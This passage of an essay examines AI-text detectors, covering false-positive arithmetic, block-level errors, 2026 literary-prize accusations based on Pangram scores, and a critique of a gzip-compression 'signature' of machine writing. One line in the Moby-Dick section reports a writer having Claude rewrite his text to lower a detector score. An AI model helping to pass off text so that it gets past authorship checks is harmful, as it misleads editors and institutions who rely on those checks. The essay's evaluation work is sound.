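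### Where the prevalence comes from

Nobody knows the prevalence exactly, and it varies by setting. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How This Small Startup Achieved a Near-Perfect Record Against AI Slop* cites Pangram's estimates that 21% of the peer reviews at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and 3% of the Amazon reviews it studied were fully AI-generated. With a likelihood ratio of 95, a flag would be correct 96% of the time at the conference and 75% of the time on Amazon. But these estimates come from counting flagged texts. If the false positive rate were 1%, about a third of the flagged Amazon reviews would have been flagged by mistake.

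Machine-written texts are probably more prevalent among those that someone checks because they already sound artificial. An editor can allow for this by starting from higher odds that the text is machine-written, but the detector may be responding to the same features of style that made the editor suspicious. If so, counting the editor's suspicion and the detector's result as separate evidence would overstate the case for machine authorship.

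Adding a second detector raises the same problem. The seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested all labelled the same 18 of 91 human TOEFL essays as machine-written. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about three at most.

### A book is many tests

Detectors usually score a long document in blocks. Suppose a book by an honest author has 200 blocks, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a false flag. The chance that no block is flagged is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%, so the chance of at least one false flag is 63%.

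The blocks often won't be independent, because they all share an author, a subject and a file format. The software can add to the dependence. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, Pangram 4 reads overlapping windows of 512 tokens and joins its labels into one sequence for the whole document. Dependence leaves the average number of false flags per book at one but changes how they are distributed.

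| How errors occur in an honest book of 200 blocks | Chance of at least 1 false flag | Chance of at least 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | 0.4% |
| In runs of ten neighbouring blocks | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| In the whole book at once | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A publisher might decide to ignore any book with fewer than five flagged blocks. This rule works very well if the errors are independent, but fails if they come in runs of ten. The publisher can't tell from the error rate for blocks which case applies, so it needs to test the rule on whole human books.

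Judging a document by its highest section score can work better than averaging the scores. Opace's *The verdict is the strongest section, never the average* (2026) describes a company's test of its own detector on 700 documents, each half machine-made. Averaging caught 29 of them, while using the highest score caught 638 at the same false positive rate for whole documents.

The rate per block also depends on the kind of text. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives the company's own figures, including 0.003% for books and 0.23% for recipes. If these apply to each block and errors are independent, a novel of 200 blocks has a 0.6% chance of at least one false flag, and a cookbook of 200 recipes has a 37% chance.

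The chance of a false flag grows in the same way when one student submits many short answers. The anonymous test *Is Pangram useful?* found that Pangram wrongly flagged some short snippets by Thomas Aquinas, and estimated that a few dozen exam answers of under 60 words would have been enough to get him accused of cheating.

### Famous texts and the *Moby-Dick* trial

Tests on famous texts can mislead in either direction. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, notes in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that text from a language model's training data can mislead detectors based on predictability. That could explain why one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage from a 2019 book by the science blogger Janelle Shane. It could also explain why the US Constitution was flagged as machine-written,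 which The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI was most definitely used in writing this article* (2023) cites as a notable error.

A classifier trained on labelled examples might label a famous book human because that book was among its training examples. Its false positive rate on classics would then understate the rate on new manuscripts. To check for this, veryfineprint, a blogger who moderates a romance-book community, bought and scanned 45 old books with no digital edition (*Scanning for Pangram errors*). Pangram split them into 8,029 segments and labelled four as AI-generated or AI-assisted. All four came from spurious tables produced by the text-recognition software. Excluding those, there were no false flags, which puts the upper limit on the false positive rate at about 0.04% if errors are independent across segments. If an error would affect a whole book at once, the sample is only 45 books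 and the limit is about 6%.

Brinsa (2026), in *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick*, got a very different result. He cut Melville's novel into blocks and ran each through Pangram. In total, 44% of the book came out as AI, though he warns that this figure depends on the size of his blocks, where he cut them and how he combined the results. He also wrote a passage himself, using only Grammarly for corrections, and Pangram labelled it 100% AI. After he had Claude rewrite it to get past the detector, the score fell to 74%.

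At Pangram's published rate for books, even 1,000 blocks would have only a 3% chance of producing any false flags, so rare independent errors can't explain 44%. The cause must be something many blocks share, such as Melville's style, the book's fame, the formatting of the file or the way Brinsa cut it. Repeating the trial with other block lengths and with an obscure novel of the same period would help to separate these possible causes. The result is hard to reconcile with the scanned books, and with the old novels in Jabarian and Imas's corpus, none of which Pangram flagged. One person ran the trial on one book, so it shows that a large error can happen but not how often.

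### The disputes of autumn 2026

In September, the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien lost his place on the long list for the Goncourt, a leading French literary prize. According to Entangled Text's *Prize-winning French novelist dropped from Goncourt list* (2026), published by a company that sells AI writing tools, a pseudonymous account had posted Pangram results labelling his novel 100% AI-generated. Orélien denies that the novel is AI-generated and says he drafted it in 2019.

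In October, the writer Vauhini Vara alleged in *The Atlantic* that an AI had written the story that won Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African writing. The organisers reviewed the case, found "no evidence" that he had used generative AI, and confirmed him as the winner, according to Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026). NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) notes that all the writers accused in the year's prize disputes were nonwhite, which has raised questions about bias.

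*Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) cites a test in which Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* had published before 2024. This is evidence against a large bias, at least for that journal's essays. But it is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 2%, and the result may not apply to short stories.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, criticises Pangram for publishing tests that each measure only one kind of error. One case study reports that its detector caught 998 of 1,000 outputs from Gemini 3.8 Flash, and another that it flagged none of 25,996 student essays. She distrusts perfect scores because test data can leak into training data. If no leak occurred, the essay result implies an upper limit of about 1 in 8,700 on the false positive rate, which supports the company's claim for student essays.

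Two other cases show how hard it is for a writer to respond. A literary agent dropped a novelist after a British publisher ran her manuscript through Pangram, even though she produced 11 drafts along with notes on characters and plot. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, argues that such material can't settle whether a writer used AI, because writers can use it throughout revision. In a WIRED story summarised by 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, makes a similar point about software that records typing, because people can type out machine text word for word. Schmidt asks why Pangram flagged the novel if two other detectors didn't. Their results are weak evidence if those detectors often miss machine text. If a detector catches only 40% of it, the absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 0.6, which barely changes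 the odds.

In Norway, a detector called Skrivera flagged 72.5% of a crime novel by Jørn Lier Horst. Entangled Text's *A 72.5% AI score for Jørn Lier Horst's bestseller* (2026) reports that Horst had used ChatGPT for research and line edits, and that his publisher says he broke no rules. Horst also says the detector scored the article he wrote in his own defence at 72%. Schnell separates steps that such disputes tend to merge. A text may resemble machine output without coming from a machine, a machine may have contributed without the author having done what critics suspect, and an author may have used AI without breaking a rule. A detector score bears mainly on whether a machine contributed.

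Spero told NPR that Pangram can make mistakes, particularly when there is little text. NPR also describes a June study of 160 academic papers in which Pangram was the most consistently accurate of four detectors. It identified AI use in 37 of the 40 papers that mixed human and machine writing. But according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*, Spero has called the detector essentially a black box that can't explain in detail why it flagged a text. A writer therefore has no detailed reasons to rebut, which makes the measured error rate more important.

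### What institutions accept as evidence

Institutions have no common rule on AI detectors. Friedman reports that Penguin Random House has said openly that it uses AI detection. The University of Calgary (2025) does not encourage detectors, citing privacy and false positives. Norway's arts council will apply new AI rules from 2027 to the books it buys and funds. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that detectors can help overwhelmed editors who check the findings, but that submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation".

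The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the most specific advice. The Guild, which represents American writers, says publishers should disclose their methods, let authors defend themselves and never cancel a contract because of a detector's result alone. It ran five detectors on ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier. Pangram gave all ten a score of 0%, while Sidekicker.ai gave them between 71% and 100%. Pangram advises teachers to start by asking the student.

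Requarth's *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix* compares detectors with forensic evidence. Courts still use fingerprints, even though examiners in one of the better studies made false matches about once in 1,000 comparisons. The comparison supports using a detector alongside other evidence if its error rate on similar texts is available. Schnell suggests gathering new evidence too, for instance by asking students to explain their argument or write under supervision.

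### What a report on one text should state

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a university asks for a report on a 900-word essay. The report should give:

1. The score and the detector's version: 0.94, version 4.2.
2. The locked threshold and the date of locking: 0.90, fixed before anyone scored the essay.
3. The error rate on similar human texts: 4 false flags among 800 essays of the same length, subject and level, or 0.5%, with a 95% upper limit of 1.1%.
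4. The true positive rate on generators the student could have used: 90%.
5. The assumed prevalence, as a range: 2% to 20%.
6. The resulting probability, or no verdict.

| Assumed prevalence | Probability at a false positive rate of 0.5% | Probability at 1.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79% | 62% |
| 20% | 98% | 95% |

The university should decide beforehand how high the probability must be. If it requires at least 95% under every assumption in the table, it should give no verdict on this essay, even though the score is above the threshold. It should also give no verdict when an essay is much shorter than the calibration texts, or when none of those texts was written by someone with the student's language background. It shouldn't certify an essay below the threshold as human-written, since this detector misses one machine essay in ten.

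## The whole standard applied to one published signature

The tests described so far check different things, and a statistic can pass some and fail others. The table lists what each test requires and what a researcher may claim when a statistic passes it.

| Test | What counts as passing | Claim that a pass permits |
|---|---|---|
| Stated claim | The humans, generators, kind and length of item, direction, smallest useful size and cause are on record before scoring | None yet, but a bad result now counts against the claim |
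| Fair comparison | The gap survives matching for length, topic, prompt and formatting, with an interval that allows for clusters of texts by author and generator | These generators differ on average from these writers |
| Known answers | The software gives the right value on artificial data as short and as strongly correlated as the real texts | The statistic measures what its name describes |
| Surrogate data | Human and machine texts differ from their own surrogates by different amounts, in a direct comparison | The difference involves structure that the surrogates lack |
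| Cause | Changing only the supposed cause changes the gap as predicted | This mechanism produces the gap |
| Simpler statistics | Adding the signature improves predictions on held-out groups by an amount fixed beforehand | The signature adds information |
| Locked threshold | Both error rates, with intervals, are acceptable on untouched texts | The score can classify single texts of this kind |
| New generators and people | The gap keeps its direction and a useful size with nothing adjusted | The difference persists |
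| Single text | Error rates come from similar texts, and the prevalence is a stated range | This text has a given probability of being machine-made |

Every later test depends on a fair comparison. Beyond that, a failure in one row needn't affect the others.

Two published checklists overlap with this standard. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of a medical test's accuracy should report, including the test's intended use, a cross-tabulation of results, confidence intervals, and whether the researchers specified each cutoff in advance or explored for it. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the list to tests that use AI. *reforms* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), published in final form as *REFORMS* in *Science Advances*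 in 2024, has 32 items for research that uses a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. The checklist covers baselines, related or duplicate items in the training and test data, and contexts where researchers don't expect their findings to hold. Both are standards for reporting, so a study that picked its cutoff from the test data can comply with STARD if it reports that choice. Neither has an item for surrogate data or for experiments on the supposed cause. But the table above is hard to apply to a study that omits what the checklists require, as the paper examined here does.

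### What gzip measures

Hadad and colleagues posted *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* on 20 February 2026. Their statistic comes from gzip, a program that shrinks files without losing any content. Deutsch (1996) describes the compressed format gzip uses in *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3*. Gzip reads a text from the start and replaces each repeated string of three or more bytes (a byte is one character in plain English) with a pointer to an earlier occurrence. In "the cat sat on the mat", the second "the" and the space after it become an instruction to go back 15 characters and copy 4. With the format's fixed codes, the pointer takes 14 bits instead of the 32 needed for the four characters. Gzip can also build a code table for each block of text, which gives frequent symbols shorter codes.

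The compression ratio is

R = compressed size / original size.

A 3,000-byte text that shrinks to 1,500 bytes has a compression ratio of 0.50, and a lower ratio means a more regular text. Deutsch says that English usually shrinks by a factor of 2.5 to 3, which is a ratio of 0.33 to 0.40. Short passages shrink less because they contain few earlier phrases for the compressor to copy.

gzip has no built-in vocabulary or grammar. After "The capital of France is", a language model gives "Paris" a probability close to 1, but gzip has to spell the word out unless it has already occurred in the same document. So the ratio measures repetition inside one text and the uneven use of characters. It says little about how probable the words were, and a text can be predictable in one sense without being predictable in the other. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* found exactly that on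 200 texts. The machine texts were easier than the human ones for GPT-2 to predict but harder for gzip to compress.

### The three comparisons

Hadad and colleagues compared human and machine texts in three settings. The first is the parallel corpus that Reinhart and colleagues built, in which six models continue human passages. The second pairs Wikipedia pages with entries in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that a language model produces by copying or rewriting text, largely from Wikipedia. The third compares Reddit posts with posts on Moltbook, a similar site where AI agents post.

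| | Parallel continuations | Wikipedia and Grokipedia | Reddit and Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | One continuation of each passage | 9,279 pages | 20,000 posts from before 2018 |
| Machine texts | Six continuations of each passage, by 2024 models | The 9,279 matching entries | 20,000 posts from early 2026 |
| Ratio of machine texts | Lower | Lower, but the gap narrows in long pages | Slightly higher |
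| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| F1, human texts | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| F1, machine texts | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Macro F1 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The accuracies and F1 scores come from a classifier that combines many small decision trees and uses about ten features, not from the ratio alone. Some of the features are variations on the ratio. Conditional compression, for instance, is the number of extra bytes gzip needs for the second half of a text after processing the first half, divided by the length of the second half. If the first half of the 3,000-byte text compresses to 800 bytes and the whole text to 1,500, the second half needs 700 extra bytes. Dividing that by the second half's original length of 1,500 bytes gives 0.47. About half of the features, such as the share of distinct words and the distance between repeats of a word, don't involve compression.

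### The claim and the comparison

The paper names its generators and texts, and it predicts a direction by describing machine text as more regular and more compressible. It sets no minimum size for a useful difference. Its stated aim is to identify a structural signature, not to propose a detector, so nobody should hold it to the error rates a school would need.

The human continuations cluster around 479 words, while the machine ones vary much more, so length alone could have produced a gap. Hadad and colleagues were right to control for this by comparing ratios only among texts of 466 to 489 words, the middle half of the human range. They report that the full corpus gives consistent results.

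But gzip works on bytes, and texts with the same number of words can differ in size. Suppose gzip compresses both groups to 3 bytes per word, and a word with its following space averages 5.5 bytes in human text and 6 in machine text. The ratios are then 0.545 for human text and 0.500 for machine text, although the machine text is no more repetitive. This could happen in practice, because Reinhart and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models overuse long nouns such as "development". Hadad and colleagues also ran gzip on the raw text of the continuations without normalising it. Line breaks, double spaces and curly quotation marks (three bytes each in the standard encoding) all affect the ratio, and these marks separated the two classes in Voznyuk and Grabovoy's benchmark. Hadad and colleagues did normalise the whitespace and encoding of the social media posts on both sides.

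Reinhart (2025), in *Human-AI Parallel Corpus*, notes that the human-written fiction is out of copyright and typically dates from before the 1930s, so part of the gap may be between old and new prose. The Reddit posts date from before 2018, which keeps machine text out of that sample but also makes them at least eight years older than the machine text. Hadad and colleagues selected Wikipedia pages with many references and revisions because they wanted entries with substantial rewriting, so the Wikipedia result applies only to heavily edited pages.

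The paper tests many texts but few generators. The continuations come from two companies' models, the encyclopedia entries come from one system, and Moltbook has an unknown mix of models. The paper gives no confidence intervals for its accuracies, and intervals that treated 40,000 posts as independent would be far too narrow.

Moltbook messages are also not all independent of one another. Krishnan (2026) compared 15,051 messages from each site, matched for length, in *Moltbook vs. Reddit* and found that 36.3% of the Moltbook messages had an exact duplicate, against 0.29% on Reddit. If copies of one post fall on both sides of a train–test split, the classifier can score well by memorizing them. Hadad and colleagues used a later and larger collection and left out the shortest posts, so their share of duplicates is probably lower, but they don't mention removing duplicates.

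Krishnan also found less varied vocabulary on Moltbook, whereas Hadad and colleagues found more distinct words there. Both can be right because Krishnan pooled the messages, so agents that repeat one another lower the overall diversity, while Hadad and colleagues measured each post separately. Compressing posts one at a time misses all the repetition between them, which may account for most of the regularity in agents' writing.

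### Known answers, and curves that change their sample

Hadad and colleagues tested gzip on artificial texts. They drew words at random from distributions ranging from uniform to a single repeated word, and the compression ratio rose with the entropy of the distribution, as it should. Documents they built from 479 randomly chosen words also compressed less than either human or machine text.

These checks resemble the white-noise tests in the early EEG work, because every word is drawn independently. They show that gzip responds to a concentrated vocabulary, but the paper's claim is about regularity in sequences. Artificial texts with a known amount of phrase repetition at several lengths would be more useful for testing that claim. They would show how large a difference in repetition corresponds to a gap of, say, 0.02 in the compression ratio, and how much of that gap could come from differences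 in text length or word length instead.

The curves of compression ratio against text length need the same scrutiny. For each text, the researchers compressed the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and averaged the ratios at each number of sentences. In the parallel corpus the human curve levelled off, while the machine curve kept falling after about 20 sentences. They interpret this as regularity that accumulates in machine text.

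A text of 479 words reaches 20 sentences only if its sentences average fewer than 24 words, so the right-hand part of the curve covers only a selected group of texts. Reinhart and colleagues observed that the Llama base models tend to repeat themselves, and a text that falls into a loop of one short sentence will have many sentences and an extremely low ratio. A few such texts could lower the machine average, and they would also explain the long tail of low machine ratios. Redrawing the curve for a fixed set of texts, with and without the loops, would show how much of the effect remains.

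The gap between Wikipedia and Grokipedia behaves differently, becoming clear at around 50 sentences and narrowing as the count approaches 500. Hadad and colleagues suggest that the model mostly rewrites the beginning of a page, so later stretches contain more of the human original. In support, they cite *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), which found that Grokipedia's articles were highly derivative of Wikipedia's but also much longer. The extra text can't all come from the Wikipedia originals, so it is less certain that the later parts are mostly human.

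gzip itself offers another candidate. It can copy only from the previous 32 kilobytes, or roughly 250 sentences of English. Past that point it can no longer use the opening of the page, so any phrase that recurs at a longer distance counts as new.

A page's ratio is the average of its parts' ratios, weighted by their length in bytes. If the gap is 0.02 over the first 250 sentences and zero over the next 250 because they are copied, the gap over all 500 is 0.01. Lighter rewriting can therefore halve the gap but can't remove it. The window limits both versions equally, so it should stop the gap from growing, not shrink it. If the gap does close, either the later Grokipedia text must compress worse than the later Wikipedia text, or the averages must describe different pages.

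The second possibility probably plays some part. Short pages drop out of the curve as the sentence count rises. Because Grokipedia's entries are typically longer, the Wikipedia average at 500 sentences rests on a smaller and more unusual set of pages. If machine sentences are also longer, machine text takes up more bytes than human text with the same number of sentences.

All of these explanations can be separated with the existing data. The researcher keeps only pages that reach 500 sentences in both versions and compresses each stretch of 10,000 bytes on its own. If rewriting becomes lighter further into a page, the gap will shrink from the first stretch to the last. If the compressor's window is responsible, the gap will stay steady across stretches, and a program with a longer memory will restore it for whole pages. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) also gives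 a simple way to find the entries that the system copied outright, which carry a notice that the content is adapted from Wikipedia. Removing them would make the machine sample cleaner.

### The shuffled sentences

The paper includes a form of surrogate data, which few studies of this kind do. For each text, the researchers shuffled the words within every sentence, compressed the result with gzip, and subtracted the original text's compression ratio from the shuffled text's. The difference measures how much word order helped gzip compress the text.

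Suppose, with invented numbers, that human texts have an average ratio of 0.52 and their shuffled versions 0.57, while machine texts have 0.49 and 0.54. Both groups gain 0.05 from word order, so the original gap of 0.03 must come from something that shuffling doesn't change, such as vocabulary or word length. If the shuffled machine texts had a ratio of 0.57 instead, word order would account for the entire gap. Hadad and colleagues plot the distributions and give the measure to their classifier, but they don't test whether the human and machine gains differ. They could do so with what they already have by averaging several shuffles for each text and comparing the gains across source passages.

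Shuffling whole sentences would test whether the regularity in longer texts comes from how the text develops, because gzip finds most of the same repeated phrases in any order. If the compression ratio changes little, the regularity comes from reused wording.

### Whether probabilistic generation is the cause

The phrase "probabilistic generation" names a cause, and one result in the paper fits it. Instruction tuning moved the Llama models' features closer to the human values, although Reinhart and colleagues found that it moved their grammar further away. Both the base and tuned versions still differed from people, so instruction tuning doesn't seem to create the compression gap, and something the models share might. For the base models, though, the cause could be their tendency to loop.

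Moltbook's agents also draw words from predicted probabilities, and their posts have a slightly higher ratio than Reddit's. Hadad and colleagues write in the abstract that the separation "attenuates", but its direction reversed. They suggest that short posts leave no room for regularity to build up and that prompts for casual conversation make the text less regular. Both explanations are plausible, but if a prompt can reverse the difference, then generating text from probabilities doesn't determine which direction it goes, and the signature belongs to particular combinations of model and prompt.

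Nobody varied the sampling rule in any of the three settings. Comparing greedy search with random sampling, ideally under both conversational and neutral prompts, would test the cause here too. Greedy search often produces loops, so its output might well compress better than sampled text. If so, the difference would come from concentrating on the most probable words, and adding randomness would reduce it.

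### What the 0.93 is worth

The parallel corpus has six machine texts for every human one. A program that always answered "machine" would be right 86% of the time, so an accuracy of 0.93 sounds better than it is. The paper doesn't give the class balance of its test set, but it can be inferred from the F1 scores.

With two classes, the F1 of a class is 2c/(2c + e), where c is the number of texts in that class labelled correctly and e is the total number of errors. An F1 of 0.80 for human texts means that c is 2e, and an F1 of 0.96 for machine texts means that c is 12e. So for every 100 errors, the classifier labelled about 200 human texts and 1,200 machine texts correctly. That is 1,400 correct out of 1,500, which matches the reported accuracy of 93%. Between none and all of the 100 errors could be human texts, so there are 200 to 300 human texts in the 1,500, or 13% to 20% (up to about 22%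 after rounding). This fits the corpus's one in seven and rules out an even split.

The same figures show that the classifier does have skill. A program that always answers "machine" has a macro F1 of only 0.46, because it gets every human text wrong. If one text in seven was human, the classifier labelled 93% of the machine texts correctly and wrongly flagged about 7% of the human ones, although the false positive rate could be as high as 12% because the figures are rounded. The cross-tabulation on the STARD checklist would have given the exact rate.

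The class balance also suggests that the classifier used texts of every length. The restriction to 466–489 words keeps half of the human texts, so human texts would remain below 22% of the total only if at least 30% of the machine texts fell into the same narrow band. That seems unlikely when the machine texts vary so much in length. Most of the classifier's features change with length, so it could have learned that texts far from 479 words are never human. A classifier that uses only the word count would show how well length alone separates the two classes.

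Hadad and colleagues did not run the test against simpler statistics. They did rank their features by Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features that contributed to it, and both the compression and the lexical features ranked high. But when features overlap, this method shares the credit among them and doesn't show what the classifier would lose without gzip. The researchers also point out that they distinguished the seven sources (people and six models) with 65% accuracy, an impressive result for so few statistics and about the same as the 66% that Reinhart and colleagues reached with 66 grammatical and stylistic features. Finding out whether gzip adds anything beyond word length, vocabulary and text length requires comparing classifiers with and without it on held-out generators.

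### Error rates and transfer

The paper uses a test set but doesn't say how the researchers formed it. Unless they put each passage and its continuations in the same split, nearly every test text in the parallel corpus shares a source passage with some training texts. This overlap probably helps a classifier of this kind less than one that takes words as input.

The other two datasets have balanced classes, so their error rates are easier to interpret. The classifier caught 76% of the Grokipedia entries and wrongly flagged 6% of the Wikipedia pages. On social media, it caught 87% of the Moltbook posts and wrongly flagged 12% of the Reddit posts. If machines wrote 5% of the posts, about 28% of the flags would be correct. These rates describe groups of texts reasonably well, but they don't justify a verdict on a single post, and the authors don't attempt one.

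The researchers used the same classifier design and features in all three settings but retrained the classifier on each dataset. Suppose the ratio has an AUROC of 0.65 in one setting and 0.35 in another because its direction has reversed. Classifiers fitted separately to each setting would both reach about 0.65, while one fixed after the first setting would get 0.35 in the second. The accuracies of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.88 therefore can't show that the same signature persists across the three settings. The paper reports no test of transfer from one dataset to another, although Reinhart and colleagues had already run one on the same corpus and found that accuracy fell sharply on scientific abstracts.

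There are signs that the signature would transfer badly. The difference in ratio reversed on Moltbook. Grokipedia's entries had higher word entropy and repeated words less often than Wikipedia's, and Hadad and colleagues note that these patterns differ from those in the parallel corpus. Outside their paper, *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* measured an average gzip ratio of 0.541 for human texts and 0.587 for machine texts, most of them by the older model Bloomz. If both sets of ratios are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04, a random human text would compress better than a random machine one about 82% of the time. That study doesn't seem to have matched lengths, and its machine texts averaged 50 verbs against 62 in the human ones, so they were probably shorter and compressed less for that reason. The study is weak evidence about machine writing,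 but it shows how easily the direction of the difference can change.

### What would settle the rest

Reports of a signature tend to conflate three claims, and the paper supports the weakest of them. On average, the continuations by six 2024 models were more compressible than human continuations with the same number of words, and Grokipedia entries were more compressible than Wikipedia pages over part of their length. A set of simple statistics also classifies texts well within each dataset, though missing details about length and splitting could affect that result. The evidence doesn't support a persistent signature, and the Moltbook reversal counts against one. No revised version, published reply or direct replication seems to have appeared since February.

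| Further analysis | What it would decide |
|---|---|
| Cut all texts to the same number of bytes, normalise spaces and quotation marks, and report the AUROC of the ratio alone for each generator | Whether the gap is more than a matter of length and formatting |
| Compare a baseline of word length, vocabulary and text length with the same baseline plus the ratio, holding out whole generators | Whether compression adds information |
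| Train on the parallel corpus and apply the classifier unchanged to the other two datasets | Whether the three results reflect one signature |
| Repeat the measurements with other compression programs | Whether the gap depends on how gzip works |
| Vary the sampling rule and the prompt for one model | Whether drawing words at random causes the gap |
| Score models released after February 2026 and newly collected human texts with nothing changed | Whether the difference persists |

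*How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026), a study of medical records, used the approach in the fourth row, running four compression programs from three families on the same text. One of them, PPMD, is the closest to a language model because it predicts each character from the ones before it. If machine text compresses more than human text under PPMD but not under gzip, its regularity is in local predictability and not in repeated phrases.

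The transfer test should come first because it needs no new texts and the signature could fail it quickly. Hadad and colleagues would have to freeze the classifier they trained on the continuations, including its direction, and score the encyclopedia entries and posts once. To keep length from deciding the result, they should first cut every text in all three datasets to the same number of bytes.
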